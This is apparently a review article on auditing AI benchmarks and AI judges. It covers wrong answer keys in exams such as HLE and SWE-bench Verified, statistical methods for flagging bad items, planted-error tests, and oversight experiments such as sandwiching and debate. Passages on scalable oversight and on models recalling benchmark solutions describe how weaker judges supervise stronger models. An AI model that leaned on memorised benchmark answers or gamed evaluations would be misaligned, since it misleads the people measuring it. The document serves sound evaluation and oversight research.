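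In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, rechecked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that 29% of the answers (± 3.7 points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. One answer gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it.

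FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had collected the questions. Authors had to write questions that models got wrong, and reviewers did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong key easily meets the first requirement, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

The 29% error rate is open to dispute. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes FutureHouse's method as combining human review with AI-backed analysis, so the figure reflects more than experts' objections. In a later review of biology, chemistry and health questions by HLE's organisers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one expert's disagreement had been enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the two reviews may therefore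 come from the rule for counting an answer as wrong, so an auditor who quotes an answer-key error rate should say how many experts had to object.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 items in the exam in two stages. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where their answers differed from the key. Experts at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, then weighed this evidence and passed an item only if its question and answer both looked sound. They passed 668 items unchanged.

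For items that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction that kept the question's original purpose. In-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced another 1,143 usable items. The remaining 689 are uncertain because experts disagreed about them, they depended on unusual assumptions, or they belonged to fields where Zhai and colleagues didn't think anyone could check an answer objectively.

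Some of the 73% of HLE items may have had correct keys, because some repairs concerned an ambiguous question or faulty notation, and other items were only marked uncertain. The changes in model scores are a better guide to how many items were wrong. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those items, they made up between 18% and 33% of the exam, consistent with FutureHouse's estimate. But Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to suggest repairs, and any repair that moves a key towards the models' usual answer will raise their scores, even if the new key is wrong.

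### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a programming benchmark whose answer keys are automated tests. An AI model receives a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and the code from before the project's developers fixed it. The model then writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. If a correct fix fails those tests, the item's key is wrong.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

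The company took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked every flaw that they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
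| Tests check for work that nobody asked for | 18.8% | The original fix solved three problems, the description covers one, and the tests cover all three |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

All 82 had passed the earlier review, in which three engineers checked each one. Reviewers reading a test can't easily tell that it will reject a valid solution nobody has written yet. The problem is much easier to see once a capable model has written such a solution and failed the test.

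The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble solving. The audit implies that at least 82 of the full 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for improvement. The true share of flawed tests could be higher, because auditing failures is a poor way to find tests that accept incorrect work.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the solutions. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

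To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5 could see the original fix while asking questions, so it could have given the answers away. A second AI judge checked for this in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

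OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, until it had built uncontaminated tests of its own. The same search found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. This suggests that SWE-bench Pro has leaked less, but it isn't evidence that the tests are sound. OpenAI's announcement includes no engineers' review of them to compare with the 59.4%.

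### Why failed items have the worst keys

The better the judge, the more of its apparent failures come from wrong keys. If the items have open answers and the judge never happens to match a wrong key, the share is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − P))

where e is the key error rate and P the judge's accuracy on items with correct keys. With 5% of keys wrong, this gives:

| Judge's accuracy on sound items | Items it appears to fail | Share of those with wrong keys |
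|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 24.0% | 21% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 99% | 6.0% | 84% |

HLE's filter would have had the same effect. If 5% of the submitted questions had wrong keys and the screening models could answer 90% of the rest, 34% of the accepted questions would have wrong keys. Nobody has published the real figures, but a fairly ordinary error rate among submissions could have led to a rate like FutureHouse's 29%.

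When a judge gets nearly every known-answer item right, a set built from the items it still fails will have an unusually high rate of key errors. An auditor may want to keep those items because they are the only ones that seem hard enough. Somebody has to check the keys one by one, because discarding everything that a good judge fails would also remove sound items. OpenAI's engineers found no material flaw in 56 of the 138 tasks, and those are probably among the most useful items in the benchmark.

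### Using other models' answers to find wrong keys

Having six engineers check each item is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to choose which keys to check first. Several of their methods compare the answers of many AI models and flag items on which stronger models score lower than weaker ones, a sign that the key may be wrong.

Land and Bikel turn this into a score in five steps:

1. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks, leaving out models whose results were nearly identical. Four of the benchmarks test AI judges by asking which of several responses is best.
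2. They removed 1,822 items that could not help the fit, mostly because every generative model had given the same answer.
3. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the generally better models had done better. Most wrong keys stay out of this step and can't distort the ability scale.
4. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted the four-parameter model to each item twice. With the ceiling d set to 1, the curve rises with ability, and a strong enough model always agrees with the key. With d set to 0, the curve falls, and a strong enough model never agrees.
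5. They compared the two fits by their log-likelihood, a measure of how probable each curve makes the answers that the models actually gave. The score is the average log-likelihood per model with d = 0 minus the same quantity with d = 1. If it's positive, the falling curve fits better and the key is suspect.

Suppose equal numbers of weak, middling and strong models agree with an item's key 60%, 40% and 10% of the time, respectively. A curve with its ceiling at 1 can't fall, so its best fit is flat at the average of 37%, with a log-likelihood of −0.657. A curve with its ceiling at 0 can follow the decline exactly, with a log-likelihood of −0.557. The score is the difference, 0.10, and Land and Bikel would put the item on their list.

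Ranking items by estimated d to find low values is little use, because the estimates cluster at the two extremes, with 12,357 items above 0.999. The fitting program can also produce a misleading value, as it did for one mislabelled item with an estimated ceiling of 0.73.

The method flagged 874 items. According to labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 81% of them had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, leaving aside those without a single best answer. A much cruder method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. The more elaborate method's advantage depends on having many models. With 29 models, its precision in the top 100 falls from 98% to 90%, and with seven it falls to 71%, below the crude count's 75%.

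Many of the errors came from copying or converting older items. The original source of a problem about a hawk dropping its prey gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a question with ten options and recorded 198.7 as the key, and JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges, copied the mistake. Other errors came from mechanical rules. The hard version of RM-Bench pairs a very short "good" response with a detailed "bad" one to test whether judges prefer style to substance. In one pair, the "good" response only restates a programming task in a sentence, while the "bad" one contains a working program. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the hard chat items in that benchmark.

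*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the correlations between items. The method starts from the usual practice of summarising an AI model by its average score. If that average contains all the information in the answers about the AI model's ability, the Rasch model must hold, and AI models that get one item right should also tend to get any other item right. An item with low or negative correlations with the rest is therefore suspect.

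Truong and colleagues ranked the items of nine benchmarks in this way and had people with relevant knowledge review the 50 most suspicious in each. In the best case, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reviewer found 16 bad items that an earlier audit had missed.

Many of the flaws on GSM8K were in the grading software, which, for example, marked "$7.00" wrong where the key was 7. When Truong and colleagues tried OpenAI's o1 model as a first reviewer on 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, and the grading was at fault in 93% of those. An auditor who finds a suspicious item should therefore check how the software compares answers before asking an expert to redo the problem.

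In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) replace the correlation with a more flexible measure. For each pair of items, they find the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the results on one from the results on the other, and calculate how much of the variation it explains. They make this figure negative if success on one item goes with failure on the other, then average each item's figures over all its pairs. Reviewers check the items with the lowest averages first.

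They tested many such statistics on benchmarks with lists of known bad items. The figures below are the probability that a statistic ranks a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one:

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues' coefficient | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation between items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
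| Truong and colleagues' correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Discrimination in the two-parameter model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new coefficient is clearly better than the last two on high-school mathematics, but the differences elsewhere are small. The comparison may also favour correlation, because some of the bad items on the lists come from the review by Truong and colleagues. Their experts saw only the 50 items per benchmark that their correlation had ranked as most suspicious. A bad item that nobody reviewed counts as good, which is another case of verification bias.

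The choice of statistic probably matters less than the choice of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. An auditor with private items would have to send them to all those models, and every company that receives an item could leak it.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the flags can vary with the models used. Hu, Liang and colleagues asked six models each question 20 times and flagged items on which stronger models did significantly worse than weaker ones. On GSM8K they flagged 4% of items with one family of models and 28% with a mixture of families. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they flagged between 48% and 58%. Land and Bikel flagged only 4% of GPQA Diamond, a subset with stricter expert checks. They used far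 more models and tested whether a falling curve fit better overall. It's hard to believe that half of GPQA's keys are wrong, so a flag based on six models is a reason to check an item but little evidence that its key is wrong.

### Models that agree with wrong keys

Known wrong keys can help test a judge, because a judge that works out its own answers should usually disagree with them. Land and Bikel checked how often each model agreed with the keys their method flagged. They looked particularly at reward models, which score responses for use in training other models. On the benchmarks for AI judges, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, compared with 38% for its peers.

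The model's developers trained it on about 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may have included some of the benchmark items. They may also have chosen training data or model versions that did well on the benchmark. The model might also have picked up the same bad labelling habit as the benchmark's creators. Land and Bikel can't distinguish between these explanations using only the answers. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible programming tasks is similar evidence, but its written reasoning makes prior exposure a much more likely explanation in that case.

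### When strong models share a mistake

All these methods can mistake a correct key for a wrong one when strong models make the same error. If weak models guess at random while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer, agreement with a correct key falls as ability rises, just as it does with a wrong key. Land and Bikel concede that the two cases can't be distinguished from the models' answers alone. On GPQA Diamond, their method flagged six of 165 items. They assume all six are false alarms because two independent experts had to answer each question correctly before it entered the benchmark, but they did not have subject experts recheck the six keys.

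The 95% precision has a similar weakness. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after reading other strong models' arguments for and against each one. If many models share a misconception, they could put a sound item on the list and then wrongly confirm that it belongs there.

Land and Bikel replied by repeating the analysis without GPT-5.4, one of the 114 models. The ranking hardly changed, and its correlation with the original was 0.999. The result therefore didn't depend on GPT-5.4's own answers, but GPT-5.4 still supplied the labels, and the other 113 models could share its mistakes.

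Their hand review is a better answer. They read every item outside GPQA with a score above 0.05 and found that GPT-5.4 had detected many real errors, but that it sometimes defended a key where the choice was a matter of taste. That mistake would make the list look worse than it is. Some errors are also too simple to leave room for a shared misconception. One GSM8K item asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key is 150, and 240 isn't among the options.

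Truong and colleagues relied on people to confirm their flags, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam. The objection therefore applies less to their figure of up to 84%, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 95% because it comes from different benchmarks.

Shared mistakes are a more serious possibility on expert-level questions, which a reader can't check with simple arithmetic. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. The answers are easy to verify and hard to guess, and a world expert could typically solve one of the problems in about a day or less.

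Chandra and colleagues at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems. When they consulted the experts who had written the solutions, the experts found subtle errors in their own work, and Astra's answer matched the corrected key in every case. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50, and each corrected key was worth 2 points. After the runs, an automated check also found two problems that did not specify a convention, so Chandra and colleagues changed the keys to accept the conventions the models had used.

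Astra's one remaining failure fits the pattern in the other audits. The problem asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

Physicists corrected these keys themselves, so the corrections probably don't come from a mistake that the models share. But Chandra and colleagues describe no similar recheck of the problems on which Astra and the key agreed. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Astra and the key could still share a mistake on some of the problems where they agreed.

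## Experiments that give AI judges items with known answers

An answer key is least trustworthy when someone had to solve a hard problem to write it. Researchers who test AI judges therefore try to find items that are hard for the judge but whose answers the auditor can be sure of. They plant an error in sound work, withhold information from the judge, use problems whose answers a computer can check, or wait for events to reveal the answer.

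### Planting an error in sound work

An auditor who changes a number in a finished paper knows exactly where one mistake is, without having to be a better reviewer than the judge. But the original paper may contain other mistakes, so the judge's other complaints could be false alarms or real discoveries.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models caught the first batch too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information instead of changing it. Of eleven systems and settings, the best (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

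Deletions make hard items, but their answer keys are less certain than those for contradictions. If the abstract contradicts a table, one of them must be wrong. But if a paper doesn't say whether its authors reported every measure they took, a careful reviewer might ask, though failing to ask isn't clearly a mistake.

The catch rate for deletions also depends heavily on the prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) removed steps from chains of reasoning and asked AI models to find the flaw. The models caught 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the catch rate to 90%, but the models then objected to half of the sound chains. Litvak did not measure false alarms. In one setting GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many were right.

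The auditor also has to make sure the judge could have found the error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and left the contradicting evidence elsewhere in each paper. The papers were all newer than the two tested AI models' training data, so the models couldn't have remembered the originals. The models caught 12% of the errors, or 22% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers and figures. They were older than Litvak's models and read different papers with different errors. Because a catch rate describes a judge only on one set of errors, the gap between 12% and 71% is weak evidence of how good AI reviewers are in general.

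A judge that already knows the original material may catch a planted error from memory rather than by checking. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), AI models acting as court judges repeated a lawyer's planted error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they may have avoided it either by checking the record or by remembering the case.

#### Pairs of sound and altered items

An auditor can estimate false alarms by also giving the judge the unaltered version of each item. *EngTrace* (2025) did this with 120 engineering solutions, and counted a defect as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original. Half of the defects were one-digit slips and half were conceptual, such as a misstated rule. The four AI judges each labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors.

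*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) uses such pairs in a protocol for laboratory work. In each fresh conversation, the judge sees either a verified report or the same report with one fact changed. The user asks for a calculation and an evaluation, then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and then asks for a line-by-line check. The teaching assistant's remark contains no evidence, so an auditor can see whether it makes the judge invent a fault in the sound report.

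Lavinda tested the free version of ChatGPT once on one sound and five altered versions of an organic chemistry report. ChatGPT found three of the five alterations after a neutral request and the other two after a hint. It also raised speculative doubts about the sound report, though it still calculated the yield correctly. In one altered report, it eventually noticed that the scale was wrong but kept a conclusion it had drawn from that scale. Auditors therefore need to score finding an error separately from correcting its consequences.

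The demonstration is too small to give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. Three of the five alterations also broke the protocol's own rule by changing more than one thing.

#### Planted and natural errors

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted errors with natural ones. The system under test turns questions into database queries and withholds answers that it scores as doubtful. Errors were planted in correct answers that the system would have released. For the kinds of error that an AI judge had to catch, the system then withheld between 70% and 91% of the altered answers. It withheld only 44% of the AI model's natural wrong answers. An auditor who used only planted errors would have expected the system to miss at most 30% of wrong answers, but it missed 56% of the natural ones.

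A set of planted errors can be too narrow even if each error looks realistic, so checking them one at a time may not reveal the problem. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people who examined faulty programs by AI models and by students mistook 84% of the AI models' programs for human work and rated their errors as more plausible than the students' own. Yet two kinds of bug made up 68% of the AI models' errors, while the students' errors were more varied and harder to classify.

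*HALLMARK* (2026), a test set for citation checkers, compared planted and real citation errors by title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of nine error types, but with only 108 real examples, it could have missed one.

### Repeated runs are not extra items

Good planted errors take work to create, so researchers often run the judge several times on each one. The repeated runs measure how consistent the judge is, but they add little information about how it would do on other errors.

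Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight pieces of code and had several AI review systems examine each piece three times. A clean copy of the file supplied the key for seven of the eight, because the difference between the two copies is the defect. With 24 results per system, two of the comparisons looked statistically significant:

| Comparison | Defects found, out of 24 | p-value with 24 independent results | p-value with 8 cases |
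|---|---|---|---|
| Two review passes against one | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Two passes (another version) against an outside tool | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |

Each system's 24 results were far from independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of system and case, the system either found the defect all three times or missed it all three times. Kwon therefore used the case as the unit of analysis. If two systems are equally good, each is as likely to get the other's results on a case as its own, so Kwon swapped their results for every possible subset of the eight cases. The p-value is the share of the resulting 2⁸ = 256 arrangements in which the difference between the systems is at least as large as the observed one. Neither comparison was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

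The two-pass system did better on five of the eight cases and worse on none. A sign test, which treats each of those five as a coin toss, gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six wins with no losses. More runs on the same eight cases would not have helped, and Kwon puts the number of cases needed at 12 to 25. The second pass may still be useful, but this experiment was too small to tell. Three systems with identical first-pass prompts found 14, 15 and 20 of the 24 defects on that pass, a spread nearly as large as the difference in the first row.

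*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) handles repeated runs the same way. A large language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each of the 24 flawed prediction models always agreed. Counting each prediction model once gives an interval of 80% to 99% for the catch rate, whereas counting all 72 runs would have given 88% to 99%.

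Kwon also used known-answer items to test the AI model that scored the reviews. The model rejected all 206 fabricated claims, but this proved little because many of them mentioned code that did not exist. Kwon then made small changes to 12 true claims that made them false. The model rejected all 12 and accepted 11 of 12 unaltered claims. By the rule of three, rejecting 12 out of 12 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 25%.

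### Hiding information from the judge

The auditor can also keep the work as it is and choose a judge who knows less. Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of experiment in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert who supervises the model with the help of an oversight technique, and an expert who takes no part in the supervision but can evaluate the result reliably. Researchers then measure how close the non-expert's supervision comes to an expert's.

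In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had participants answer questions and discuss them with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, was designed to have the same gap between experts and non-experts. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions, and other specialists in the same field answered them and suggested revisions. Skilled people from other fields then tried them with full use of the web, spending more than half an hour on each question on average. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, when guessing would give 25%, so a non-expert judge can't simply look up the answers. But the specialists' 65% is also a reason to doubt some of the answer keys, even though some of their misses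 were slips they recognised afterwards.

Sandwiching guarantees that somebody knows the answer, so it can't include questions that no expert can answer. Those are the questions that oversight techniques are ultimately meant for. Also, the judge is handicapped only by a lack of knowledge, which a technique may reduce simply by passing on facts.

#### Debates with a hidden text

Debate experiments illustrate this last point. In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one AI model argues for one answer. Many experiments used questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work and notes that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can read the story too. Part of the original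 gain probably came from debaters quoting the right passage, which doesn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't evaluate it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, instead of a hidden text, and recruited non-experts. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

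Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a single debate, but was about 50% after consultancy. Combining several judges in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The improvement from a single debate is statistically significant and shows that debates corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges may still have done little better than guessing, which would give 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, in which case the confidence interval for 57.6% runs from about 48% to 68%.

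Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. Both judges already knew most of the answers, so items that were hard for people were not hard for them. An auditor who wants an AI judge that doesn't know the answers has to weaken it, which can change the result. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an additional rebuttal helped a weakened judge but showed no benefit for the normal judge in preliminary tests.

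#### Hiding the key

The simplest thing to hide is the key itself, and it makes a large difference. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had four small open-weight AI models rate known-right and known-wrong answers to 1,500 questions on a five-point scale:

| | Average rating of right answers | Average rating of wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question and answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
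| Judge also sees the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

These judges gave right answers a 4 or 5 in 98% of cases when they could see the reference answer, but in only 73% when they couldn't. A judge that sees the reference answer only has to compare two pieces of text; otherwise it has to know the answer or work it out. An auditor must therefore test the judge with the same information it will have at work, because passing with a reference answer in the prompt doesn't show that it can judge without one.

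Guerra and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the judges' ratings. The model passed all its standard checks, and only the known answers showed that the judges were poor at telling correct from incorrect answers.

### Letting a computer check the answer

For some tasks, a program can determine whether an answer is right. If the program's tests are sound, the auditor can create any number of answer keys, even for problems that no available expert could solve.

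Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One AI model proposed a solution, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

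Because the answer keys were exact, Elasky and colleagues could also examine why debate helped in some cases. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

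Computer-checkable tasks may make a judge look more resistant to bias than it is, because the judge can often run a check itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives AI judges a misleading hint about an answer and observes whether they change their verdicts. If a test settles the matter, the judge has a clear pass or fail to weigh against the hint. If the evidence is scattered across files and web pages, the judge has to decide what to look at, and the hint can influence both what it searches for and how it interprets what it finds. The paper presents this as an interpretation, not a measured effect. If this is right, a judge's resistance to bias on programming tasks will overstate its resistance elsewhere.

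### Waiting for the outcome

When neither an expert nor a program can settle a question, the auditor can sometimes wait for the outcome. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) describes studies in which AI models pick the better of two research ideas before anybody has run the experiments. The results then become the answer key. If the auditor records the verdicts before the results exist, no judge can have seen the key. This method also doesn't require an expert who is better than the judge.

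The drawback is that the worse idea sometimes wins by luck. Suppose the better of two ideas wins 80% of the time. A judge that always picked the better idea would match the outcome only 80% of the time, and a judge that picked it 90% of the time would match the outcome 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of the time. This is the same calculation as for a key error rate of 20%. The auditor can correct for luck only by knowing how often the worse idea wins, which auditors rarely know.

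The outcome may also measure something other than good judgment. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) counts an AI model's forecast as a success if a later paper carries out the idea. Broad forecasts match more papers, and one model that scored well also made broader forecasts, so its score could reflect vagueness. In other cases, a judge may fail an item only because the text it reads doesn't contain the answer. In a small blind study in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an AI judge that read only the text often couldn't tell a research idea that somebody had carried out from an untested one.

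Waiting for outcomes also delays the audit, and a fund that uses an AI judge to compare investment proposals wants to know whether to trust the judge before the returns come in. For use in the meantime, *ValueBlindBench* (2026) tests whether the ranking holds up when the judge is changed or someone tries to game the scoring. The protocol withholds rankings that fail, which can prevent them from misleading anyone, but a stable ranking may still be wrong.

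### What item response models add

Most of these experiments report a catch rate or accuracy. Psychometric studies fit item response models instead, and some also deal with ratings on a scale.

Choi and colleagues use the graded response model, a form of item response theory for ordered ratings. It gives the chance that a judge awards at least a rating of k:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

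Here θ is the quality of the piece of work, not the judge's ability. α is how sharply the ratings respond to quality, and βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of awarding at least k. The chance of a rating of exactly k is the chance of at least k minus the chance of at least k + 1. For example, if α is 2 and the thresholds for ratings of 3 and 4 are −0.5 and 0.5, work of average quality (θ = 0) has a 73% chance of at least a 3 and a 27% chance of at least a 4, so its chance of getting exactly a 3 is 46%.

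Choi and colleagues made trivial changes to the judge's prompt, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. Each version of the prompt gets its own α and thresholds, while the quality of each piece of work stays the same. They then calculated two figures:

- Prompt consistency. For each version, they measured how much estimated quality varies among pieces of work with the same rating. They divided the standard deviation of that figure across versions by its average, and accepted results up to 0.10.
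- Marginal reliability. This is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. They accepted 0.7 or more.

None of the seven AI judges met both standards on every criterion. The two figures also measure different faults. When the judges rated images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the consistency figure ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Those judges ranked images steadily with any one prompt, but a trivial rewording of the prompt changed how they used the scale. In a test on dialogues, more detailed instructions generally improved consistency but hardly changed reliability.

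Neither figure requires an answer key or measures accuracy, so a judge that always preferred longer summaries could do well on both. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges with human raters in a second stage. For summaries, the estimated quality rose with the human scores. For some image ratings it levelled off or fell, which suggests that the judges and the people were rating different things.

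#### Which items are hard, and for whom

Cong and colleagues studied 17 AI graders and sorted students' answers into five equal groups by how hard they were to grade. In the hardest group on one dataset, the most robust grader they examined was right 17% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2%, while guessing among the five labels would be right 20% of the time. Difficulty was measured by the graders' own mistakes, so their accuracy had to fall from group to group, and answers with wrong keys probably ended up in the hardest group. The differences between graders are more informative. Accuracy fell gradually for some graders and sharply for others with similar overall scores.

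On hard answers, graders increasingly chose "partially correct", whatever the true label was. An audit set of only plainly right and plainly wrong answers would not reveal this pattern.

One way to find items that are hard for a judge is to ask people which ones they found hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this on 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 AI models had rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted a statistical model that accounts for the summary's quality, each rater's strictness and the strictness typical of each criterion, then measured how far the actual ratings were from its predictions. Large gaps on an item indicate that raters behave erratically on it.

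People and AI models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but very little on which were hard to rate (0.15). With only the three expert raters and the larger AI models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but fell to 0.09 for difficulty. More items counted as hard for AI models than for people on factual consistency (75% versus 51%), but fewer did on coherence (35% versus 57%).

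Small groups of raters give noisy estimates of difficulty, which would weaken the correlation even if the same items were difficult for people and AI models. These figures also measure disagreement rather than error, because the summaries have no answer keys. Still, the evidence is against choosing items for an AI judge by how difficult they are for people. An auditor should try the items on AI models instead.

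### Does accuracy on checkable items carry over?

The most serious objection to known-answer items is that trustworthy answer keys are hardest to find for the work that most needs oversight. An auditor can write a key for a programming problem, but not for the question of whether a research plan is wise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar argument about training. It gives reasons to doubt that AI models trained on easily checked tasks will become reliable at open-ended research. It attributes their existing success at open-ended tasks such as writing to training on similar tasks with human feedback. If skill at checkable tasks doesn't reliably carry over to open-ended ones, an audit that uses only checkable tasks can't show that a judge is reliable at open-ended work.

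Some evidence suggests that a judge's weaknesses do carry over from one set of items to another. Cong and colleagues measured how steeply the performance of each of their 17 graders declined from easy to hard answers. The slopes on their two datasets had a correlation of 0.84, so a grader with a steep decline on one usually had a steep decline on the other. But both datasets consist of short answers to science questions. Across more varied tasks, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that AI models judge solutions more accurately on tasks they are better at solving. An auditor can use this to predict roughly where a judge will be weak. The relation varies by task, because a Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

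*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI judges recognise fewer correct answers as problems get harder, which lowers their sensitivity. Their specificity, or ability to reject wrong answers, has no predictable relationship with difficulty. It depends more on which model made the error, because stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. Specificity measured on a weak model's errors will therefore overstate how well a judge catches a strong model's errors, even on the same problems.

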